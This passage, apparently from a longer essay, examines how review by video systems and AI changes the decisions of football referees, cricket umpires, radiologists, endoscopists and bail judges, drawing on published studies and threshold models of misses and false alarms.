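Assistants still make the final decision on whether to flag. The system determines only position, so officials still have to decide whether an offside player who never touched the ball interfered with play. The Premier League's guidance for 2026/27 gives the technology a narrower role, speeding up the VAR's checks of close calls, and keeps the delayed flag.

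### Penalties, cards and home advantage

Video review has made final decisions more accurate. *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2020) covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries, in which VARs made 9,732 checks that led to 795 reviews. Accuracy rose from 92.1% for the referees' initial decisions to 98.3% after the VAR intervened. This compares two stages of the same decisions, so it measures how much review corrected but can't show whether having a VAR made the initial decisions better or worse.

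Holder, Ehrmann and König (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, examined whether referees changed their behaviour after Germany's Bundesliga and Italy's Serie A introduced VAR in 2017/18. The total number of penalties per season hardly changed, but the number that referees gave without the VAR fell by more than a quarter. Holder and colleagues suggest that unsure referees preferred getting the system's help to being corrected by it afterwards. If so, referees raised their threshold for giving a penalty and left the VAR to add the ones they missed.

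The same pattern could appear even if referees hadn't changed. Suppose they gave 100 penalties a season before VAR and still give 100 afterwards. If VARs cancel 25 of these and add 25 that the referees missed, the season again ends with 100 penalties, but referees gave only 75 of them without the VAR's help. To rule this out, researchers would need to include the penalties that VARs cancelled, which a count of awarded penalties normally leaves out.

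Red cards given without the VAR fell by more than 30%, but VARs intervened in only 31 red-card decisions in the first season and 9 in the second. The paper's tables imply that the total also fell, from 319 red cards in the two seasons before VAR to 265 in the two after. More than half of the drop in cards given without the VAR therefore came from fewer red cards overall, perhaps because players who knew a VAR was watching committed fewer serious fouls.

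The evidence on home advantage is mixed. Before VAR, Serie A referees added slightly less time to close matches when the home team was a goal ahead, and Holder and colleagues found no such pattern afterwards. VARs don't review added time, so any change would have come from the referees themselves. But the standard error of the later estimate is larger than the original bias, so the bias may have persisted. The Bundesliga showed no clear bias in added time in either period.

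Home teams in the two leagues still received more penalties than away teams, and VARs intervened about equally often for both. Holder and colleagues think home teams earn the extra penalties by attacking more. In contrast, *Effects of the Video Assistant Referee on Games in the Bundesliga* (2024) concludes that VAR can only partly counteract referees' bias, because human bias remains in the process.

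Some decisions that VARs couldn't review also changed. Holder and colleagues cite earlier research on the same two leagues that found fewer offsides, fouls and yellow cards after VAR arrived. The offside count may have fallen because assistants who keep the flag down leave an offside unflagged if the attack fails, but attackers may also have timed their runs more carefully.

*Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (2024) reports that, within matches, referees showed twice as many yellow cards per minute after an intervention, while the rate of fouls did not change significantly. Referees may become stricter after a correction, but the incidents that lead to interventions also anger players, and angry players collect more cards.

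### Leg before wicket and "umpire's call"

In cricket, a batter defends three wooden stumps and is out if the bowler hits them with the ball. A batter whose leg stops a ball that would have hit the stumps can be out "leg before wicket", or lbw. The umpire has to judge where the ball bounced, where it struck the batter and whether it touched the bat first (QUT, 2020), and then predict where the ball would have gone. Ball tracking makes the same prediction by extending the ball's measured path past the batter's leg.

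Cricket's Decision Review System (DRS) gives each team a limited number of challenges. An off-field third umpire reviews them using replays and ball tracking. Players first used such reviews for lbw in July 2008, in a match between Sri Lanka and India, and the system formally launched in November 2009.

Because the projected path is uncertain, the DRS has a category for marginal results. If the tracking shows the ball only clipping the stumps, for example, the result is "umpire's call" and the initial decision stands. Two identical balls can have different outcomes after review if the umpire gave one batter out and the other not out. According to The Cricket Monthly, the former Sri Lanka captain Kumar Sangakkara objected that a ball shown to be hitting the stumps should be out whatever the umpire had decided, but the tracking only estimates whether the ball would have hit them.

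### More lbws for spinners, fewer for fast bowlers

Many commentators believe that the DRS made umpires more willing to give batters out. ESPNcricinfo's *Are umpires giving more lbws now than they did before the DRS?* (2020) checked this against the records of Test matches, the longest form of international cricket. The table shows lbws as a share of the wickets (dismissals) credited to bowlers.

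| | Ten years before July 2008 | July 2008 to early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All bowlers | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Spin bowlers | about 17% | about 21% |
| Fast bowlers | about 18% | about 15% |

The overall share barely changed because a rise for spinners, who bowl slowly and make the ball turn off the ground, offset a fall for fast bowlers. Date (2020) found in *Is the DRS a good thing?* that finger spinners gained much more than wrist spinners. Left-handed batters, who had always been less likely than right-handers to be out lbw to spin, lost that advantage.

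Much of the rise in spinners' lbws probably came from umpires' initial decisions. TechCentral reports that spinners took many lbws in a series in the United Arab Emirates, but only a few came directly from reviews. Spinners' lbw share also rose in one-day cricket and was almost 50% higher at the 2011 World Cup than in 2007, according to ESPNcricinfo. But the tournament's move from the Caribbean to South Asia may explain some of that rise, because spinners' chances of an lbw also doubled when the World Cup first moved to South Asia in 1987.

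### Learning, fear and a change in batting

Umpires used to doubt that a ball would have hit the stumps if it struck the front leg of a batter who had taken a long stride forward. Ball tracking then showed umpires and television viewers that many such balls would have hit. The cricket writer Scyld Berry, quoted in The Hindu's *What changes has the ICC made to the way LBW decisions are*, thought this had led umpires to err in the bowler's favour.

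The opposite trends for spinners and fast bowlers fit this explanation. Before the DRS existed, ESPNcricinfo's *A lowdown on lbws* described two common mistakes that tracking had exposed. Umpires gave batters out to balls that would have passed over the stumps, and they turned down good appeals because they thought the ball would miss the stumps to the side. Correcting the first mistake produces fewer lbws, which could hurt fast bowlers because they generally get more bounce, while correcting the second produces more, which could help spinners.

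Fear of being overturned doesn't explain the opposite trends by itself, although it would give umpires a reason to study the tracking. The direction of the reversals doesn't fit that explanation either. *What Technology Says About Decision-Making* (Shivakumar, 2018) reports that teams challenged 1,201 decisions in Test matches between 2009 and 2014 and had 310 of them reversed. In an earlier version of that study, challenged lbw decisions of "out" were 75% to 182% more likely to be reversed than those of "not out", according to Chicago Booth Review's *How well do umpires make decisions?* (2015).

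An umpire who wanted to avoid reversals would have responded to those figures by giving fewer batters out. But the figures don't prove that umpires were biased against batters, because a batter often knows whether the ball touched the bat first and so may choose challenges better than the fielding team.

"Umpire's call" should also weaken the fear of reversal, since it protects the initial decision when the tracking is marginal. In September 2016, cricket's authorities reduced this protection for "not out" decisions, as ESPNcricinfo's *New DRS rule for lbws is great news for bowlers* (2016) explains. If umpires feared reversal, they should then have given more batters out, but the overall lbw share was only 17.0% in the five years to early 2020, slightly below the average since 2008. This is weak evidence that fear didn't affect their decisions, because batters were adapting over the same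 period.

Because batters could no longer rely on a long stride to save them from lbw, they began to defend with the bat in front of the leg instead of beside it. Bowlers also aimed straighter. The share of wickets that are lbw depends on these changes in play as well as on the umpire's threshold.

Suppose umpires used to give out 40 of every 100 batters whose legs stopped a ball that would have hit the stumps, and now give out 60. If batters also let such balls hit their legs a third less often, the number of lbws stays at 40, and the totals don't show the large change in umpiring. Measuring the umpires' threshold for giving a batter out would require tracking data for every ball that struck a batter's leg, including those that nobody challenged.

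Comparing the same umpires in matches with and without the DRS would help show whether they give more lbws because they have learned from televised tracking or because they fear being reversed. India refused the system for years, so umpires in its matches could learn from the tracking without facing reversals. If they gave spinners as many lbws in those matches as in others, after allowing for the pitches and players, learning would be the better explanation.

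### Deference to the first decision

Reviews that people run take longer than a Hawk-Eye replay. In the 13-country football data, the median review took 62 seconds when the referee used the pitchside monitor and 15 seconds when the referee relied on the VAR's account. IFAB sets no time limit because it puts accuracy ahead of speed.

Calling a foul, unlike measuring a distance, is a matter of judgment, so people can disagree about it and influence each other. A referee usually goes to the monitor because the video assistant referee (VAR) thinks the decision was clearly wrong, and the VAR selects the camera angle and replay speed. The referee's second look is therefore not independent of the VAR's opinion.

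Deferring to the initial decision limits interruptions but leaves many errors in place. Under the threshold rule, a VAR who intervenes only when at least 90% sure of a mistake treats a wrong reversal as nine times as bad as an error that stands. If that VAR thinks there is a 60% chance that a foul deserved a penalty, the referee's decision stands, whether or not the referee gave the penalty.

Leaving a doubtful penalty to the VAR is risky for a referee, because the correction fraction is lowest for close decisions, where the referee is most tempted to wait for help. An assistant who delays the flag on a close offside runs less risk, because the VAR can measure the attacker's position. "Umpire's call" resembles the football standard in protecting the first decision, but its limits are numerical, so a cricket umpire can know in advance how large an error must be for review to overturn it.

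A second yellow card in a match sends a football player off. Under a new rule, Premier League VARs can overturn one from 2026/27 if the referee clearly should not have shown it, but they can't add one that the referee should have shown. A referee who relies on the VAR is therefore likely to show more second yellow cards, while one who fears being overruled is likely to show fewer. The league has told referees to punish clear offences whether or not the player already has a card.

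## Misses that leave a record: radiologists and other clinicians

A football referee usually learns within a minute or two if the VAR disagrees. A radiologist who overlooks a breast cancer may not hear of it for a year or more, until the woman has symptoms and another doctor checks the old mammogram. By then the cancer has had time to grow, anyone reviewing the mammogram knows where to look, and the patient may sue.

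A false alarm has much milder consequences for the radiologist than a miss. The follow-up tests cause anxiety and sometimes include an unnecessary biopsy, but they usually show within weeks that there is no cancer. Radiologists therefore accept many false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) found that radiologists in the German screening programme recalled 41.9 of every 1,000 women, of whom 6.2 had cancer. That is nearly six false alarms for each cancer found.

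### Skill and threshold among radiologists

Radiologists differ in both skill and threshold, and the two are easy to confuse. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists in the US veterans' health system diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Radiologists received X-rays largely at random, so each saw a similar share of patients with pneumonia. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists had differed only in their thresholds. Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

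A less skilled radiologist can have good reason to diagnose disease more often than a more skilled one. Suppose two radiologists weigh misses against false alarms in the same way, and both diagnose pneumonia whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds one half. One has a d' of 2 and the other a d' of 1, so their thresholds are c = −0.35 and c = −0.69. The more skilled radiologist misses 9 of every 100 pneumonia cases and raises 26 false alarms per 100 patients without pneumonia. The less skilled one misses 12 and raises 58. If a hospital told the less skilled radiologist to raise fewer false alarms, that radiologist would miss more cases.

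The same arithmetic complicates any study of automated help. A machine that helps radiologists see better should also lead them to raise their thresholds, even without fear or complacency, because they no longer need as many false alarms to avoid a miss.

### Advice during the reading

A machine can be used at three points in a radiologist's work. It can give advice before or during the reading, or sort cases before anyone reads them. It can also check a finished reading and raise an alert if its result differs from the radiologist's, and only this third use is review in the strict sense.

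The oldest of these tools, computer-aided detection, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Radiologists were supposed to look at the images first without the marks and then with them. But the marks appeared before the radiologist had settled on a reading, whether or not the radiologist had already noticed the spot, so they served as advice on a decision that was still being made.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software. At those seven, the share of cancers that screening found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, an increase that chance could easily explain. Radiologists flagged 12.8% of women without cancer, up from 9.8%, and biopsies increased by about a fifth. These rates give a d' of 2.15 before and 2.13 after, so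 the radiologists had become no better at telling which women had cancer. Over the same period c fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which means they had become readier to call a mammogram suspicious.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) similarly compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and the false-alarm rates were almost identical. Among radiologists who worked both ways, the detection rate was significantly lower with the software. The earlier study's extra false alarms had disappeared, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most of the software's marks, but the software still brought no benefit.

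A missing mark can also mislead readers. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that used mammograms on which the software had failed to mark a cancer. Readers without the software recognised 46% of these cases as cancer, while readers with it recognised 21%.

Newer systems are far more accurate, but radiologists don't necessarily gain from seeing their results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with and without an AI system's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion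 of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Access to clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to these effects.

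Radiologists' gains and losses cancelled out on average. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when they had been unsure themselves. They did worse when the AI gave a middling probability, or when they had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

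log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Here d is a weight, unrelated to d'. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the AI's likelihood ratio covers only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's result too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both judgments were based on the same X-ray.

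A radiologist can make both mistakes at once. Suppose a shadow leads the radiologist to put the odds of disease at even. The AI's result would triple those odds if it were independent evidence, but it rests partly on the same shadow, so the right multiplier is only 1.5. If the radiologist ignores the overlap and gives the result half its weight, the odds are multiplied by the square root of 3, or about 1.7, which is still too much even though the radiologist has undervalued the AI.

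Because of these mistakes, the best arrangement in the data left most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The experiment tested only advice that radiologists could see. Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility of a system that combines the radiologist's probability with its own and then makes the decision. They note that radiologists might strategically report a probability they don't believe, and they leave that question to later research.

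### After the machine is switched off

AI advice may also change how clinicians work on days when they don't have it. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark likely growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date.

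The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

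The endoscopists may have found fewer adenomas because they became worse at recognising them, searched less thoroughly, or began to want stronger evidence before stopping to examine a spot. To tell the last explanation from the other two, researchers would also need to know how often the endoscopists removed harmless tissue in each period. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the drop seems to be in less advanced ones, although advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

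The drop may also have had nothing to do with AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear decline, but they didn't know why the colonoscopy had been ordered for more than a third of the patients. The study also had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked during the same months without ever using AI.

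Workload is another possible explanation, since busier endoscopists may have had less time to look. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, counting procedures with and without AI, even though it leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the system arrived.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but dispute the word "deskilling". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills that clinicians need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate checks of performance with and without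 it.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which endoscopists using AI moved their eyes less across the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They suspect endoscopists start looking for the machine's markings instead of for polyps.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and say the field still has to establish whether the effect is real. There is also evidence against the effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal".

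If the effect is real, it also distorts randomised trials in which the same endoscopists work with AI on some days and without it on others, because a decline in their unaided work makes the AI look more useful than it is. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the share of patients in whom endoscopists find an adenoma by about 8 percentage points, while many observational studies have found no benefit. Budzyń and his co-authors suggest that this distortion may contribute to the difference.

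None of this shows how clinicians act when they expect a machine to check their work. On days without AI, the endoscopists knew no machine would help them, so they can't have been relying on one to catch what they missed.

### Sorting cases: the Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can improve screening comes from a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

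Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Both groups had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The table compares these figures with those for the older software.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, before the software | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Fenton and colleagues, after | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
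| Lehman and colleagues, without the software | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| Lehman and colleagues, with it | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| Gommers and colleagues, without AI | 73.8% | 1.5% | 2.81 | 0.77 |
| Gommers and colleagues, with AI | 80.5% | 1.5% | 3.03 | 0.66 |

Rates can be compared within each pair of rows but not across studies, because screening practices differ by country and the studies used different follow-up periods to identify missed cancers.

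A lower threshold can't explain the Swedish result. With a d' of 2.81, the control group would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 2.6% to detect 80.5% of cancers, or 11 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The AI group's false-alarm rate was 1.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.4% to 1.6%, so the AI group was on a higher ROC curve. Its cut-off stayed in the same place relative to the bell curve for women without cancer. Its c is lower only because c is the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and that midpoint moves when the curves separate.

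The improvement is in the combined performance of the radiologists, the AI and the sorting rule. It doesn't show whether any individual radiologist became better at reading mammograms or changed their threshold.

It also consists mostly of extra cancers found at screening. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combined with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years, and a few might never have caused any. However, the detection rate rose for invasive cancers, which are more dangerous, and not for cancers still confined to where they began.

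The trial can't test how expecting review affects radiologists' decisions, because the AI did its work before they decided. Radiologists who had the AI's help finding suspicious areas made no unaided reading for it to check. Some of them may have read less carefully because they trusted the AI's sorting, or more carefully because it had singled out a case. The trial's totals would include those effects but can't separate them out.

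### Checking a finished reading

The German study by Eisemann and colleagues includes review in the strict sense. In the study, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened about 462,000 women between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI for every examination.

The viewer has a feature called a safety net. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist calls it normal and the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert. The AI can't change the radiologist's decision. If either radiologist considers the mammogram suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall the woman.

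Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net flagged 3,959 examinations. In 2,233 of them, a radiologist using the viewer had called the mammogram normal and so saw the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls overall.

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, about an eighth of all those found in the AI group. The true number may be somewhat lower, because in many cases only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, and the other might have spotted the cancer without help.

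After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, while recalling slightly fewer women (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000). As in Sweden, finding more cancers without more recalls suggests better discrimination. But besides providing the safety net, the viewer labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. Because the study combined review with sorting, its result can't be attributed to either alone.

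Radiologists could also choose their viewer. Some read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers therefore had to change their planned analysis to give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Several checks supported the adjusted result, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

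The safety net can prevent misses by alerting radiologists, but it doesn't alert them when a suspicious mammogram is probably harmless. Under the private-cost formula, this could raise a radiologist's threshold for recalling women. In the earlier example, a radiologist recalls women at a 5% chance of cancer, treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the radiologist expects the safety net to catch 30% of misses with no personal consequences, a miss becomes only 13.3 times as bad, and the threshold rises to 7%. The threshold could fall instead if radiologists find the alerts embarrassing or worry about who can see them.

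The published results can't show which of these happened, if either did. They show how many misses the review corrected, but not whether radiologists read differently because they expected to be reviewed. The slightly lower recall rate could reflect a higher threshold for recall, or equally, radiologists' trust in the "normal" labels. A direct test would assign the viewers at random, hide the labels, and compare radiologists' first readings, before any alert, with their own readings in the ordinary viewer.

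Two British studies of AI as a second reader can't answer the question either. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) includes arbitration, in which a further reader settles disagreements. It uses the mammograms of 50,000 women, taken from 2016 so that researchers could follow them for three years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) applies Google's system to 115,973 past mammograms. The AI found 54.1% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, compared with 43.7% and 4.8% for the first human reader. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised cancer detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%.

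A simulation of this kind uses archived decisions by first readers, radiologists who expected a human colleague to read the same mammogram. Using these decisions means assuming that the radiologists would have made the same ones if they had expected a machine. A study of anticipated review would need to test that assumption.

### Disagreement on file

The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of the women involved may later turn out to have had cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow them up. If the hospital has kept the alert, a lawyer could show that the system flagged the cancer and the radiologist dismissed it.

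Bernstein and colleagues tested whether such a record changes what radiologists decide. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. In each session they said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three they saw results that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. The researchers made twelve of these results wrong on purpose, with eight abnormal results for healthy patients and four normal results for patients with cancer.

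In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In the last, they were again told that the results would stay, and a box outlined the suspicious area. The table shows how often the radiologists made a mistake on cases the AI got wrong.

| | False alarms (AI wrongly said "abnormal") | Misses (AI wrongly said "normal") |
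|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Seeing a wrong result at all had by far the largest effect. Keeping the result on file added 5.5 percentage points to the false alarms (p = 0.03) and 6.3 points to the misses, though chance could explain the increase in misses (p = 0.13). If both increases are real, the record made radiologists more likely to agree with the machine, whichever answer it gave. Greater caution about missing cancer can't alone explain both increases, because it would have reduced misses.

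The evidence is thin because the analysis includes only five radiologists, and the difference in false alarms amounts to about 2 readings out of 40. The radiologists also knew that they were taking part in research and that no patient could sue, which may have weakened the effect. Agreeing with the AI is harmful only when it is wrong, and on the other 78 X-rays, where its result was correct, radiologists did better with it than without it.

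In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, attributed the effect to fear. A radiologist may be right to disagree with the AI a hundred times, he said, but the one mistake "is now in the patient's file". The experiment still tested visible advice, but it comes closer to anticipated review than the other advice studies do, because it varied whether someone could later compare the radiologist's answer with the AI's.

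Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether radiologists have reason to fear being held liable for misses. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. When the case didn't mention AI, about 56% sided with the patient. The share was half when an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

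These figures give a rough idea of how fear of a lawsuit might move a threshold. Suppose a radiologist without AI treats a missed bleed as nine times as bad as a false alarm, which means a threshold of 10%. If the weight the radiologist gives a miss changes in proportion to the jurors' verdicts, the threshold drops to about 8% when the AI has flagged a bleed and rises to about 11% when it hasn't. The radiologist leans towards the AI's answer in both cases, even without learning anything from it about the patient. The shift is small, but it is in the same direction as the results of the 2023 experiment.

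A real lawsuit would differ in many ways. The participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas a jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. The experiment also left out cases where a false alarm harmed the patient, so its results don't show how much AI changes the consequences of that error.

Telling participants how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it isn't.

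Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge a miss. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, describes a radiologist who rejects an AI system's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then receives a drug that makes the bleeding worse and suffers permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result visible, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

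That is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment who blamed a radiologist working without AI, although the participants were different. Attitudes may also change. In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Bernstein said that views of AI and of human liability are "evolving quickly along with the technology".

In the double reading, as in review, the radiologist answers first and the machine second. Jurors seem to see an independent first reading as a sign of care, so a radiologist who works this way has less to fear from overruling the machine. The experiment included no radiologists, so it doesn't show whether they would overrule the machine more often.

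## Disagreeing with a machine or a higher court: judges, child protection and office work

A missed cancer usually comes to light eventually, as does a bail judge's mistake in releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, but a needless detention stays hidden.

A machine's recorded opinion mostly changes the consequences of a visible mistake. If releasing someone proves to be a mistake, a judge who went against the machine's warning has more to explain, while one who followed its recommendation can point to it. Similarly, a radiologist who overruled a correct AI had more to fear from jurors. The machine's recommendations to judges are advice rather than review, but other people can later compare them with the judge's decision.

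### Cover for releasing a defendant

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, where the advice changed while the information behind it stayed the same. Court staff used a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to score each defendant from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Within 24 hours of booking, an officer described the case to a judge by phone and could mention whether the score was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release.

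In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The scoring didn't change, and judges could already hear the risk levels, so if recommendations matter only as information, this one should have had no effect. If they also protect judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient towards defendants with low and moderate scores but not towards those with high scores.

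Before the law, about 31% of defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail. After it took effect, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, with no similar rise for high scores. The increase was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

Information may still explain part of this, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had already used it by looking at cases near the border between low and moderate scores, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. A "low" label raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases.

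After allowing for this, the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points to a starting rate of 16% near the border between moderate and high scores, an increase of 30–40%. Judges also became more lenient towards people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. The rate for this group rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%, although a judge can easily see that such a person is low risk without a checklist.

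Albright attributes this to the reputational cover that the recommendation gave judges. In New York, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant killed someone after getting a low bail that went against the risk assessment, and the district attorney faced calls for removal over the bail.

But the Kentucky recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought lawmakers were entitled to make it, rather than to protect their own reputations. In a later version of the abstract, Albright writes more broadly of recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", which is consistent with both explanations.

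The study shows that judges raised their threshold for demanding money bail, but it doesn't count their errors. If they were still as good at telling risky defendants from safe ones, they detained fewer people needlessly and released more by mistake.

In the bail decisions described in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and only 12% of those to release. A recommendation to detain should discourage release, since it makes releasing the defendant riskier for the judge. But fear of defying a recorded warning can't have been the main influence on these judges, although the figures also depend on how readily the algorithm recommended detention.

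### When a recommendation becomes a default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default that is costly to depart from. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. Let C_D be the cost of a needless detention, C_R the cost of a mistaken release, and p the probability of misconduct, given everything the judge knows, including the recommendation. By the usual threshold rule, the judge should release the defendant when

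p ≤ C_D / (C_D + C_R).

The model adds a private penalty for errors made against the recommendation. A mistaken release costs the judge an extra Δ_R if the algorithm recommended detention, and a needless detention costs an extra Δ_D if it recommended release. The judge now has two thresholds for release:

after "detain": p ≤ C_D / (C_D + C_R + Δ_R)

after "release": p ≤ (C_D + Δ_D) / (C_D + C_R + Δ_D)

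Suppose a mistaken release is four times as bad as a needless detention. The judge should then release anyone whose risk is 20% or less. If defying a recommendation to detain makes a mistaken release twice as bad for the judge, the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 4 + 4), or 11%. A defendant with a 15% risk then stays in jail only because the judge would look worse if the release turned out to be a mistake.

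A recommendation to release raises the judge's threshold for detention. If it doubles the weight the judge gives to a needless detention, from 1 to 2, the threshold becomes 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%. If it instead gives the judge cover, halving the weight of a mistaken release from 4 to 2, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), also 33%. The judge's decisions alone don't show which weight changed, but cover is the more plausible explanation for bail, where a needless detention rarely embarrasses anyone later.

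McLaughlin and Spiess also use a stylised example to show how the penalty keeps the judge from making full use of what they know. The judge and the algorithm each see a different, independent number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The defendant will misbehave if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above one half, and the judge sees only the recommendation.

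The table shows this calculation for 1,000 defendants when the two errors are equally bad. In the third row, a mistaken release against the recommendation is three times as bad for the judge as any other error.

| | Judge detains above, after "release" | Judge detains above, after "detain" | Needless detentions | Mistaken releases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
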